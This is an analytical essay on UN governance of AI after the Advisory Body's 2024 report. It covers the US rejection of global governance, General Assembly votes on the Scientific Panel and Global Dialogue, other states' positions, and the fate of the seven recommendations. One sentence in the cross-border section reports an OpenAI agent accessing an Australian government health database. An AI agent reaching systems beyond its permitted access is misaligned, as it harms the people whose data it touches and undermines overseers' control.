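Since 2025, the US government has objected not just to inspections but to any UN governance of AI, whether or not another body is doing the job. This differs from the charge of duplication, which fails wherever critics can't name an existing body that does the work. If no organisation helped governments tell each other about AI accidents, for example, someone who objects only to duplication would have to accept a new UN forum for this, or at least a new task for an existing one. Someone who thinks the UN should not govern AI could leave the gap open or fill it with a group of allies.

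People who hold this view usually give three reasons: each country should decide its own AI policy, authoritarian governments have too much influence in UN bodies, and international rules slow innovation. Someone can hold one of these without the others. For example, a government that worried only about authoritarian influence could sign a strict treaty with other democracies, but anyone who cared mainly about national control would object to it.

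The trade associations CTA and WITSA had made a similar objection to the interim report. The Trump administration has raised the objection against the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and UN governance of AI in general. Whether the objection also applies to the Advisory Body's seven recommendations depends on what they would have let the UN do.

### From "premature" to "totally reject"

The US broke sharply with its earlier position in Trump's second term. The Biden administration had called new UN mechanisms premature but accepted that the UN had some role in AI, as the first Trump administration more or less had. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the US endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Both are international efforts to guide AI policy,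 though neither is part of the UN.

The US moved towards this objection in stages. In February 2025, it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, though officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan complained that international efforts favoured "burdensome regulations" and that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition.

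Yet on 26 August the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote, though the US could have forced one. At the same meeting, the American delegate called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

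Four weeks later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the US totally rejected attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also rejected some of the reasons for wanting governance, calling social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" ideological fixations, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He said over-regulation makes people more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He wanted allies to build their own AI systems with American technology instead.

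Trump had been more accommodating the day before. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that he said the US would develop an AI system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and that the UN could play a "constructive" role. Checking whether countries comply with a weapons treaty is more intrusive than anything in the seven recommendations, so the administration evidently doesn't object to all international verification, at least when it concerns biological weapons and the US leads the work. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that people had misread American scepticism, but he was too optimistic, given what followed.

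In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the Scientific Panel's 40 members. According to AP, the US and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said the US would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

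The last complaint is about procedure and could be met by changing it. Guterres replied that the members came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office. All three belong to the UN system, so their review wouldn't reassure anyone who distrusts the UN. Ukraine abstained for a narrower reason, which was its objection to one Russian member.

Kratsios repeated the policy at the New Delhi summit that month. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative.

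In June, the State Department sounded a little more open to international cooperation. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* reports. He said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

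Any opening from the US did not extend to a UN framework. In September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that the US rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day, Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations opposed new UN institutions for AI and preferred to work with like-minded countries. But Biden's officials asked for evidence of gaps, which could in principle have changed their minds. Such evidence would not persuade an official who thinks AI is outside the UN's competence. Much of the West shared American doubts about the Compact's AI proposals in 2024, but in 2026 the European and Asian allies of the US broke with it and voted for the Panel's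 members.

### What governments were voting on

It would be easy to read these votes as verdicts on the Advisory Body, but none of them was about its report.

| Date | What governments decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | Adopted without a vote |
| Late 2025 | A resolution on military AI | Opposed by the US, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi |
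| February 2026 | Appoint the Panel's 40 members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
| November 2026 | A Russian draft on the UN's role in AI and development | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstentions, in committee |

The February vote is the most relevant because it chose the people who would carry out a version of recommendation 1. But a government could vote for them while opposing the global fund or the AI office.

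The resolution on military AI lies outside the report's seven recommendations. The US had supported a similar text in 2024. This time its delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that many supporters of the Panel objected to the draft put to the vote in November. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI in development, which sounds like something the Advisory Body would have welcomed. The objections are therefore easy to misread as opposition to that role. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text sought to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada,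 speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The US complained that the text favoured particular technologies, a narrower complaint than Trump's. The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

### What other governments want from the UN

In September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council that his government supported the UN "playing a central role in global AI governance". He wanted rules "based on broad consensus", which would let any government, including his own, delay them. He also condemned "high fences around a small yard", which CSIS reads as a clear reference to American export controls. CSIS thinks China sees the UN as a way to weaken American leadership in AI and win goodwill among developing countries.

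China has also promoted its own body outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it in July 2026, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Participants in a Brookings discussion noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. It might complement the UN's work, but it is not obvious why a government that wanted AI governance to run mainly through the UN would need a second organisation.

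The European Union supports a UN role with conditions. When the General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, Denmark spoke for the EU and stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's openness to people outside government. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, put more weight on sovereignty, equity and help for developing countries. The two positions conflict over how to choose the experts, because a panel chosen purely on merit might leave out many countries. The EU also has its own binding AI law, so it can support discussion at the UN without depending on the UN for regulation.

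The United Kingdom has increasingly looked outside the UN for an agreement on AI. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Security Council in 2025 that countries must work together at the UN to ensure that AI strengthens peace. But the initiatives he praised were Britain's own AI Security Institute and the safety report that Bengio chairs. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

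The G20 includes the US, China, India and Brazil, so Burnham would have the most important governments in a much smaller group than the UN. Most African countries would have no seat of their own, though the African Union is a member. Using the G20 would not remove the American objection either, since independent checks under an international agreement are close to what Trump says he rejects. Burnham's choice suggests doubt that the UN could deliver such an agreement, rather than a belief that it has no right to try.

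Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called at the General Assembly in September 2026 for regulation of AI and large technology companies, though such rules need not come from the UN. India has kept its options open. It offered a university to the UN's training network, joined France's talks on AI around the G7, and hosted the summit where Guterres sought money for a global fund and Kratsios rejected global governance.

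African governments have made some of the clearest requests for UN leadership. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Security Council that a few countries and companies controlled most AI development, and asked the UN to lead in shaping an "inclusive and equitable governance architecture". Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism" and wanted global standards that could be adapted to different countries. But support in principle doesn't guarantee a vote, and Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because poor countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue.

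### Two meanings of sovereignty

Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, listed sovereignty first among the concerns that the Global Dialogue had to address. Kratsios also appealed to sovereignty at the same meeting but reached the opposite conclusion.

For Kratsios, a country is sovereign when no international body tells it what to do. Attaf worried about a country's control over its own data and about foreign technology. He said Africa has 18 per cent of the world's population but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations on information technology. He also refused to let Africa become a "lab rat" for AI, especially in the military.

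A country that relies on foreign AI companies won't gain much control if the UN stays out of AI governance. If a foreign company runs its hospitals' software, an international agreement on access to data might give its government more choices than it has now. The United States already hosts the leading companies and can regulate them whenever it wants, so the sovereignty argument for the American position is strongest when applied to the United States itself.

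The American alternative would leave other countries dependent in a different way. At a June 2026 meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI and chip supply chains, Helberg promoted "innovation sovereignty". According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said that countries need not control every part of the technology and should aim to contribute to future breakthroughs. This is sensible for countries that could never afford a complete chip industry. But Brookings reports that many members wanted reassurance about their access to advanced American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A ministry that relies on such a model depends on US government decisions in which it has no vote.

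American officials care about which AI policies other countries adopt, as well as who decides them. They have warned the EU against further regulation of AI, and Helberg said in April 2026 that Europe was falling behind in technology. Such warnings don't violate anyone's sovereignty, but if every country may choose its own AI policy, some will choose a strict one.

### Authoritarian influence and the cost of rules

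The Russian draft is the best recent evidence for the second premise. Its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), and it passed despite objections from most of the large democracies that spoke. The text is milder than that list suggests, since it calls for protecting human rights throughout an AI system's life and leaves out military uses. Mexico voted for it but asked governments to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue.

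Authoritarian governments can win votes on AI at the UN, but that doesn't mean democracies should stay away. CSIS argues that American withdrawal leaves a leadership gap that China appears ready to fill, which is the outcome Lovelace said she feared. The US could answer that taking part lends respectability to decisions it can't control, but this is less persuasive because the UN bodies don't make binding decisions.

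Authoritarian governments don't always want the UN involved either. Russia joined the US in voting against the resolution on military AI. It also told the Security Council that general discussion of AI was outside the Council's mandate, and complained that Western states had too many seats there. A year later it took its own draft to a committee where every member state has a vote. Governments' views on what the UN may discuss seem to depend a good deal on which UN body is discussing it.

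The premise about innovation is weaker as an objection to the final report, because a company has nothing to comply with when scientists publish an assessment or diplomats compare their countries' laws. The argument would matter much more against an agency that licensed models, since a developer might have to wait months for permission to release one.

The US government accepts some oversight of AI developers. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing, which is consistent with Kratsios's dislike of heavy regulation, but it also shows that his government sees a public interest in what companies release.

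### How much the replies establish

Defenders of the UN's role can answer that none of the report's seven recommendations would bind a state. This refutes the claim that the Advisory Body wanted the UN to dictate AI policy. *Kratsios On AI*, from the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, praised Kratsios for telling the UN that it would not dictate to the US, but the report had not proposed that it should.

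Kratsios's later warning about "drift" is harder to answer, because the Advisory Body left open the possibility of a stronger agency, and a modest panel could be the first step towards it. But General Assembly resolutions on AI don't bind member states, treaties bind only the states that join them, and the US can veto any binding decision of the Security Council. The more realistic worry for Washington is indirect pressure on American companies. If the Dialogue led a hundred countries to require the same safety tests, those companies would have to meet the requirements to sell there, whatever the US government thought.

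Another reply is that AI's effects cross borders. The Center on International Cooperation gives an example from September 2026, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia could have had complete control over its own AI policy and still suffered the intrusion, because the company that built the agent was in another country.

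This shows that Australia needs cooperation from the US, but not that the cooperation has to come through the UN. The US and China trust each other very little, yet they have made their own narrow agreement about AI incidents. Two governments can probably agree on a warning system faster than 193 can. The case for a UN forum is that the same incidents can affect other countries, which have no part in the deal. The Advisory Body's policy dialogue would at least have given those countries a place to ask questions.

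Universal membership is also the basis of the UN's claim to legitimacy. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council that AI governance must be "anchored in the legitimacy of the United Nations system". Every government can speak at the UN, including those that the G7 and the G20 leave out. But many of these governments are unelected, and the General Assembly gives Tuvalu the same vote as India. Universal membership is therefore a better basis for deciding who gets a hearing than for writing detailed rules that everyone must obey. The Advisory Body mostly proposed hearings, advice and help, which need less legitimacy than binding rules would.

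### What the UN can do while the US objects

The US hasn't withdrawn completely. It was absent from the Global Dialogue's ceremonial launch in September 2025, but Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke at the first full session the following July. Two American academics serve on the Scientific Panel despite their government's vote. The American companies Microsoft and Meta joined the discussion at the launch, although Meta also encouraged other countries to follow the American AI Action Plan.

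With that level of participation, the UN can, without American consent, publish evidence, train officials and help governments compare laws. A country with few experts of its own could use the Panel's findings to decide what to ask of a company that wants to sell software to its schools.

The UN can't make the leading developers open their laboratories or report their accidents. In September 2026, Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and said that the countries leading the technology must share information about emerging dangers. The US is the most important of those countries, so the framework would be seriously incomplete without its help. Axios (2025) pointed out that the US might also stay outside any global agreement on how to respond to an AI disaster. CSIS concluded that the US position substantially reduced the Dialogue's relevance in the near term.

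Participants in the Brookings discussion agreed that American involvement would improve any forum's chances. One of them thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than create new frameworks. That would suit the many governments that don't want to choose between the UN and the US. Costa Rica helped lead the negotiations that created the Panel and the Dialogue, and El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue. Both countries joined Pax Silica in June 2026, as did Panama, whose foreign minister had told the Security Council nine months earlier that the world urgently needed an international regulatory framework for AI.

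These governments can take what they learn in one group to the other, but they can't keep the Dialogue going by themselves. Its current mandate covers only one more session. To extend it, governments will have to return to the General Assembly, where the US could demand the vote it didn't ask for in August 2025.

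## The defence that it was the most states would accept

People who defend the Advisory Body's modest proposals can point to that August 2025 resolution, on which no government called a vote. They argue that states in 2024 did not want to create a powerful international agency, that light bodies can start work quickly and grow stronger later, and that a process that includes every country is worth having even while it is weak. They conclude that the seven recommendations were about as much as anyone could have got.

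The conclusion also depends on the assumption, which none of these premises supports, that asking for more would have produced less. The Advisory Body was only giving advice, so governments could have rejected a proposal for an agency and still created a scientific panel. Asking for little helped only if a bolder report would have made governments suspicious of all its proposals.

The $10 billion fund proposed in March 2024 was a small test of this defence. American officials objected, but the Compact still included the panel and the dialogue, and governments asked António Guterres to look into ways of paying for AI capacity. So one expensive request did not stop governments from accepting cheaper ones. But the Advisory Body soon dropped the figure, and governments would probably have found a fund less alarming than an agency with inspectors.

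### Who made the argument

The core of the defence is in paragraphs 181 and 182 of the final report. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that member states had not yet shown "much appetite" for an "expensive new organization". It said it was mindful of the UN's shortcomings and of "what could realistically be achieved within a year". Near the end, the members admitted that they had hesitated between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition", and "resolved to do both". Their claim to have done both is hard to reconcile with the defence, because a report that aimed high wouldn't need excusing as the most that states would accept.

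Guterres didn't present the report as a compromise either. In his video message for the launch, *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, he fully supported all seven recommendations and called on member states to "be bold". He also said that the report was "not the end of our journey", which is closer to the premise about growth. By the time the Global Dialogue opened in July 2026, he was stressing inclusion. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), he said the Dialogue gave every country "a seat at the table" for the first time, but that governments now had to turn participation into action.

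Ian Bremmer, a political scientist and founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, was one of the Advisory Body's two rapporteurs, the members responsible for reporting its work. His company GZERO Media covered the launch in *The UN unveils plan for AI*, which disclosed his role. The article quoted the members' warning against relying on market forces and a "fragmented patchwork", and their hope for an inclusive system within five years. It is a friendly summary of the report and contains no separate evidence about what states would have accepted.

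At least two members have since wanted more than governments delivered. Jaan Tallinn joined the experts who asked the General Assembly to start work on a convention on artificial general intelligence. Virginia Dignum co-wrote a July 2026 critique, listed by Brookings, arguing that the Scientific Panel's first report did not establish its independence. She was criticising how the Panel works rather than how much the Advisory Body had asked for.

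### Whether states would have accepted more

In paragraph 181 the members judged the merits of an agency with enforcement powers as well as its political prospects, writing that nobody had yet made the case for one. If that case was weak, they were right to leave the agency out whatever governments wanted. If it was good but unpopular, they were unusually well placed to argue for it, because they served as experts in a personal capacity and, unlike diplomats, didn't have to consider what governments would accept. The members noted that climate change "evolved from a niche concern to a global challenge". That happened partly because scientists kept pressing reluctant governments to act.

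The members gave only a general impression of what they had heard in their consultations, without saying which governments were reluctant or how many. Stronger evidence for their defence came later, when governments weakened even these light proposals while negotiating the rules for the Panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly wouldn't agree to a second meeting each year, so it was very unlikely to agree to inspections.

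Critics can reply that negotiators tend to cut down whatever they are given. If the Advisory Body had proposed an agency, even the reduced version might have been stronger than what exists now. No one can rule this out from the record, because the Advisory Body never gave governments such a proposal.

Some people with influence over AI now want more. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio called for a shared system for reporting AI incidents and international agreements on making AI safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what the most advanced systems can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states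 to evaluate advanced systems.

These requests go well beyond the final report, which included incident reports only as something states would share voluntarily. They weaken the idea that companies would resist anything stronger. But states decide what the UN adopts, not Altman and Amodei, and the US government, which has the most power over their companies, rejects global governance of AI. The Advisory Body's claim was about what states would accept, and it has held up fairly well.

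### From the Compact to the August 2025 resolution

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments decided to establish a scientific panel and start a global dialogue. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations on how each would work, and the UN General Assembly adopted the result on 26 August 2025.

An entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), says the final report's recommendations "provided inspiration" for the Compact. That is plausible only if earlier versions of the recommendations count, since a draft of the Compact already included a panel in April 2024, before the final report came out. The 2025 resolution recalls the Compact and several other resolutions but doesn't mention the Advisory Body.

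The resolution requires the Panel to give governments one summary report a year, but not the quarterly digests the Advisory Body had wanted. The report can include thematic briefs if the Panel's members see a need. It must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and draw on existing research. The Panel's co-chairs discuss its work with the General Assembly up to twice a year, so governments can question them regularly.

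The Dialogue was cut back more than the Scientific Panel. It meets once a year for at most two days, rather than twice a year as the Advisory Body proposed. The Advisory Body also wanted states to use it to share information about serious AI incidents, but the resolution does not list incidents among its topics. A government could still raise one under the heading of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, though nothing encourages it to. Neither the Dialogue nor the Panel may deal with military AI.

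The statements on the day suggest that both main groups had made concessions. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations, and warned others not to mistake this for compromise on its core priorities. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus and said it sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN remained relevant.

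Outside observers also thought the agreement was worth having. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called it a "timely and substantive step" when consensus was hard to find. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* was less favourable, describing a "minimum common denominator" outcome. That description is close to what defenders claim, because if governments could agree on only the minimum, a more ambitious text would have lost some of them.

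It is easy to exaggerate how much the states agreed on, because a UN text can pass by consensus when no government asks for a vote, even if some dislike it. Rahimi-Midani (2025) wrote in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* that all 193 member states had reached consensus on how to govern AI, but the US publicly rejected global governance of AI within a month.

In February 2026, the US asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US delegate urged the UN to concentrate on "core missions" such as peace and human rights. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote, as did Mexico.

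The main reason to ask for so little was to keep every state's support, but the leading AI power withdrew anyway. This damages the defence more than any flaw in the resolution does. Defenders can answer that 117 governments, including many American allies, voted for the panel's members, and that a stronger panel might have lost some of those votes too.

### What became of the seven recommendations

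| Recommendation | Status by December 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Adopted, with a narrower task | The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and it published its first findings in July 2026. |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Adopted but weakened | It meets once a year instead of twice and has dates for only two sessions. |
| 3. Standards exchange | Altered | Standards bodies run a searchable database, which doesn't evaluate the standards. |
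| 4. Capacity network | Launched, without the planned fund behind it | It started in July 2026, and more than 20 countries have nominated centres. |
| 5. Global fund | Not created | Guterres was still asking governments to support it in July 2026. |
| 6. Data framework | Unsettled | The August 2025 resolution did not create one. |
| 7. AI office | Altered | The UN has a broader digital office, and support for the Panel comes from across the UN system. |

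The resolution covers only the Panel and the Dialogue, so its omission of the data framework doesn't mean governments rejected the framework. They haven't formally refused the fund either.

The table is also relevant to the premise about speed. Governments created the Panel and the Dialogue 11 months after the final report, just within the year the Advisory Body had in mind. But the Panel had no members until February 2026, and the Dialogue and the capacity network did not begin until July, almost 22 months after the report.

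If light bodies take nearly two years to set up, a treaty-based agency would probably have taken much longer. That supports both the choice to begin with something small and the critics who wanted governments to start on the harder tasks in 2024. Governments could have created the Panel while asking a separate group to work out what an agency would do.

### Whether light bodies grow

The Advisory Body argued that international rules often start small. Its main example was chemical weapons, which states restricted in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 before agreeing on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. The rules did grow, but this took 94 years, and armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War. Because AI is developing so fast, the example does more to show the risks of starting small than to defend it.

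The climate panel is closer to what governments have created. The members credited it with giving governments a shared understanding of the problem and steering them towards "concrete policy deliverables". But the panel never acquired power over emissions. States took on obligations through separate treaties that they had to negotiate themselves.

The Financial Action Task Force, another of the Advisory Body's models, became influential, but it began with few members. None of the Advisory Body's examples is a discussion forum that was open to every state and later acquired inspectors. The AI Panel could still make a treaty more likely, but doing its job well won't be enough to turn it into an agency.

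Critics also worry that weak bodies become substitutes for strong ones. A minister can appear active on AI by giving a speech in Geneva and doing nothing more. There is little sign of substitution so far, as officials have continued to ask for more. After the Panel published its findings, Volker Türk called for red lines and Britain's prime minister proposed an international agreement on human control of AI. It is early, though, and the risk would be greater if governments began to answer such requests by saying that the Dialogue was dealing with the matter.

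Governments will have a chance to strengthen both bodies when they review the Compact in September 2027. Under the resolution, they "may" then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. They could let the Dialogue lapse, but would need a new agreement to give it a stronger role. Advisory Body members named thresholds for considering stronger institutions, but the resolution doesn't tie the review to any of them.

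### What the first Global Dialogue produced

The first Dialogue followed six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings. Over two days in Geneva, it covered AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights with human oversight. More than 60 ministers came, according to CADE. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries, both higher than the co-chairs' figures. By either count, the Dialogue reached far more governments than the G7 or the OECD could.

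Its main written outcome was an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, published on 8 September. It identified four areas of "emerging convergence", as UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes:

- AI could do a great deal for development if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries benefit, so they need sustained investment.
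- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

Almost any government could agree with these statements without changing a law or spending money. This is unsurprising because the resolution called for a summary from the co-chairs, not commitments. A more interesting question is whether governments meant the same things by the statements.

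The defence probably holds on human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an assessment by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China. The statements of Japan and Türkiye also left out human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in human rights law. The scholars concluded that countries are divided over the need for a human rights approach.

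Leaving out human rights is weaker evidence of opposition than it seems. Japan hardly opposes them, and every government that let the August 2025 resolution pass had accepted a paragraph about protecting them. But Uruguay, a member of the Group of 77, mentioned human rights when it spoke for itself, and the bloc's joint statement did not. This suggests that some members didn't want the reference, or at least that none thought it worth arguing for.

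The same scholars thought the UN might get actual commitments on one theme, universal access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. The consultations support this view. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most of the others put safety first. Yet governments have been slowest to fund capacity building, so the priority they state is a poor guide to what they will do.

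Children's safety may be easier. The co-chairs raised it repeatedly, and Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge at the opening. The G7 had already adopted commitments on protecting minors in June, so any progress would not be due to the Dialogue alone, but the Dialogue could bring in countries that had no part in the G7's text.

In January, the Center on International Cooperation had set the Dialogue a demanding standard of six outcomes from its first two sessions, including a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI and a way to make national rules compatible. It also warned that the first session must not become "two days of scripted national statements". The co-chairs' summary is not one of the six outcomes, but the second session could still produce some of them.

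Judgements since then have been favourable but cautious. The EU's diplomatic service called the meeting a milestone, and five civil society coalitions called it a "welcome beginning", according to the Global Network Initiative. Several participants in the Brookings discussion were optimistic on balance, and more than one thought it was the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and couldn't see where it would lead.

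As Joris de Mooij wrote in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes substantive agreement harder to reach. Whether a weak but universal process is worth having therefore depends on its purpose. The first Dialogue did reasonably well at giving a hearing to countries that other forums left out. Aneja and Gupta saw the choice of co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia as an attempt to move away from the "usual clique" of Western nations.

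Inclusion did very little to influence the companies building the most powerful AI, since the US barely took part and the Dialogue can't bind anyone. It might still matter indirectly, through shared requirements for AI products, but that would take a much more specific text than the summary.

The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea were named co-chairs of the second Dialogue in October, according to the Center on International Cooperation. They have to negotiate its "common understandings". If these turn out to be another four statements that nobody could oppose, defenders will find it harder to say that the process is making progress.

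### Which objections match what states refused

Several of the changes that governments made in 2025 match what critics had asked for.

| What governments decided | Who had asked for something like it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The Panel assesses existing research | The business groups ICC and CCIA | It is cheaper, and the climate panel works in the same way. |
| Support for the Panel comes from across the UN system | UN agencies, and critics of a central office | Governments avoided paying for a new office. |
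| The Panel and the Dialogue get no guaranteed new money | American officials, who opposed new funds | The UN was already short of cash. |
| Panel members keep disclosing their interests throughout their terms | ARTICLE 19 and other campaigners | It is an ordinary safeguard for an expert body. |

Governments could satisfy critics who wanted the UN to do less by doing nothing, while those who wanted more needed 193 governments to act. Anyone who predicted in 2024 that the UN would not create an enforcement agency would have been right even if no diplomat had read their arguments. The outcome is therefore weak evidence that the business groups and the UN agencies won the argument, or that most human rights groups and people worried about catastrophe lost it.

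If governments declined to set up a strong AI office, several objections could explain the result. They may have thought the office would duplicate the agencies' work, cost too much, or give the Secretariat too much influence. Different governments may also have voted the same way for different reasons.

Cases where the objections predict different results are more useful. Someone who thought every proposed body duplicated existing ones would have expected governments to reject the Panel and the Dialogue too, but governments created both. Someone who thought cost was the main obstacle would have expected the network to start before the fund, and it did. Those who worried about central control were right about the AI office, but the power the Secretariat didn't get went mostly to governments rather than to the companies and campaigners these critics wanted to protect.

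The decisions fit a simple explanation, which is that governments accepted bodies that cost them little and couldn't tell them what to do. They would have had reason to prefer such bodies even if nobody had criticised the report.

The evidence of cause is better on one point, the Panel's secretariat. Tony Oweke's account of UN entities lobbying governments suggests that the duplication argument succeeded there partly because the agencies making it had something to gain and were talking to the decision-makers.
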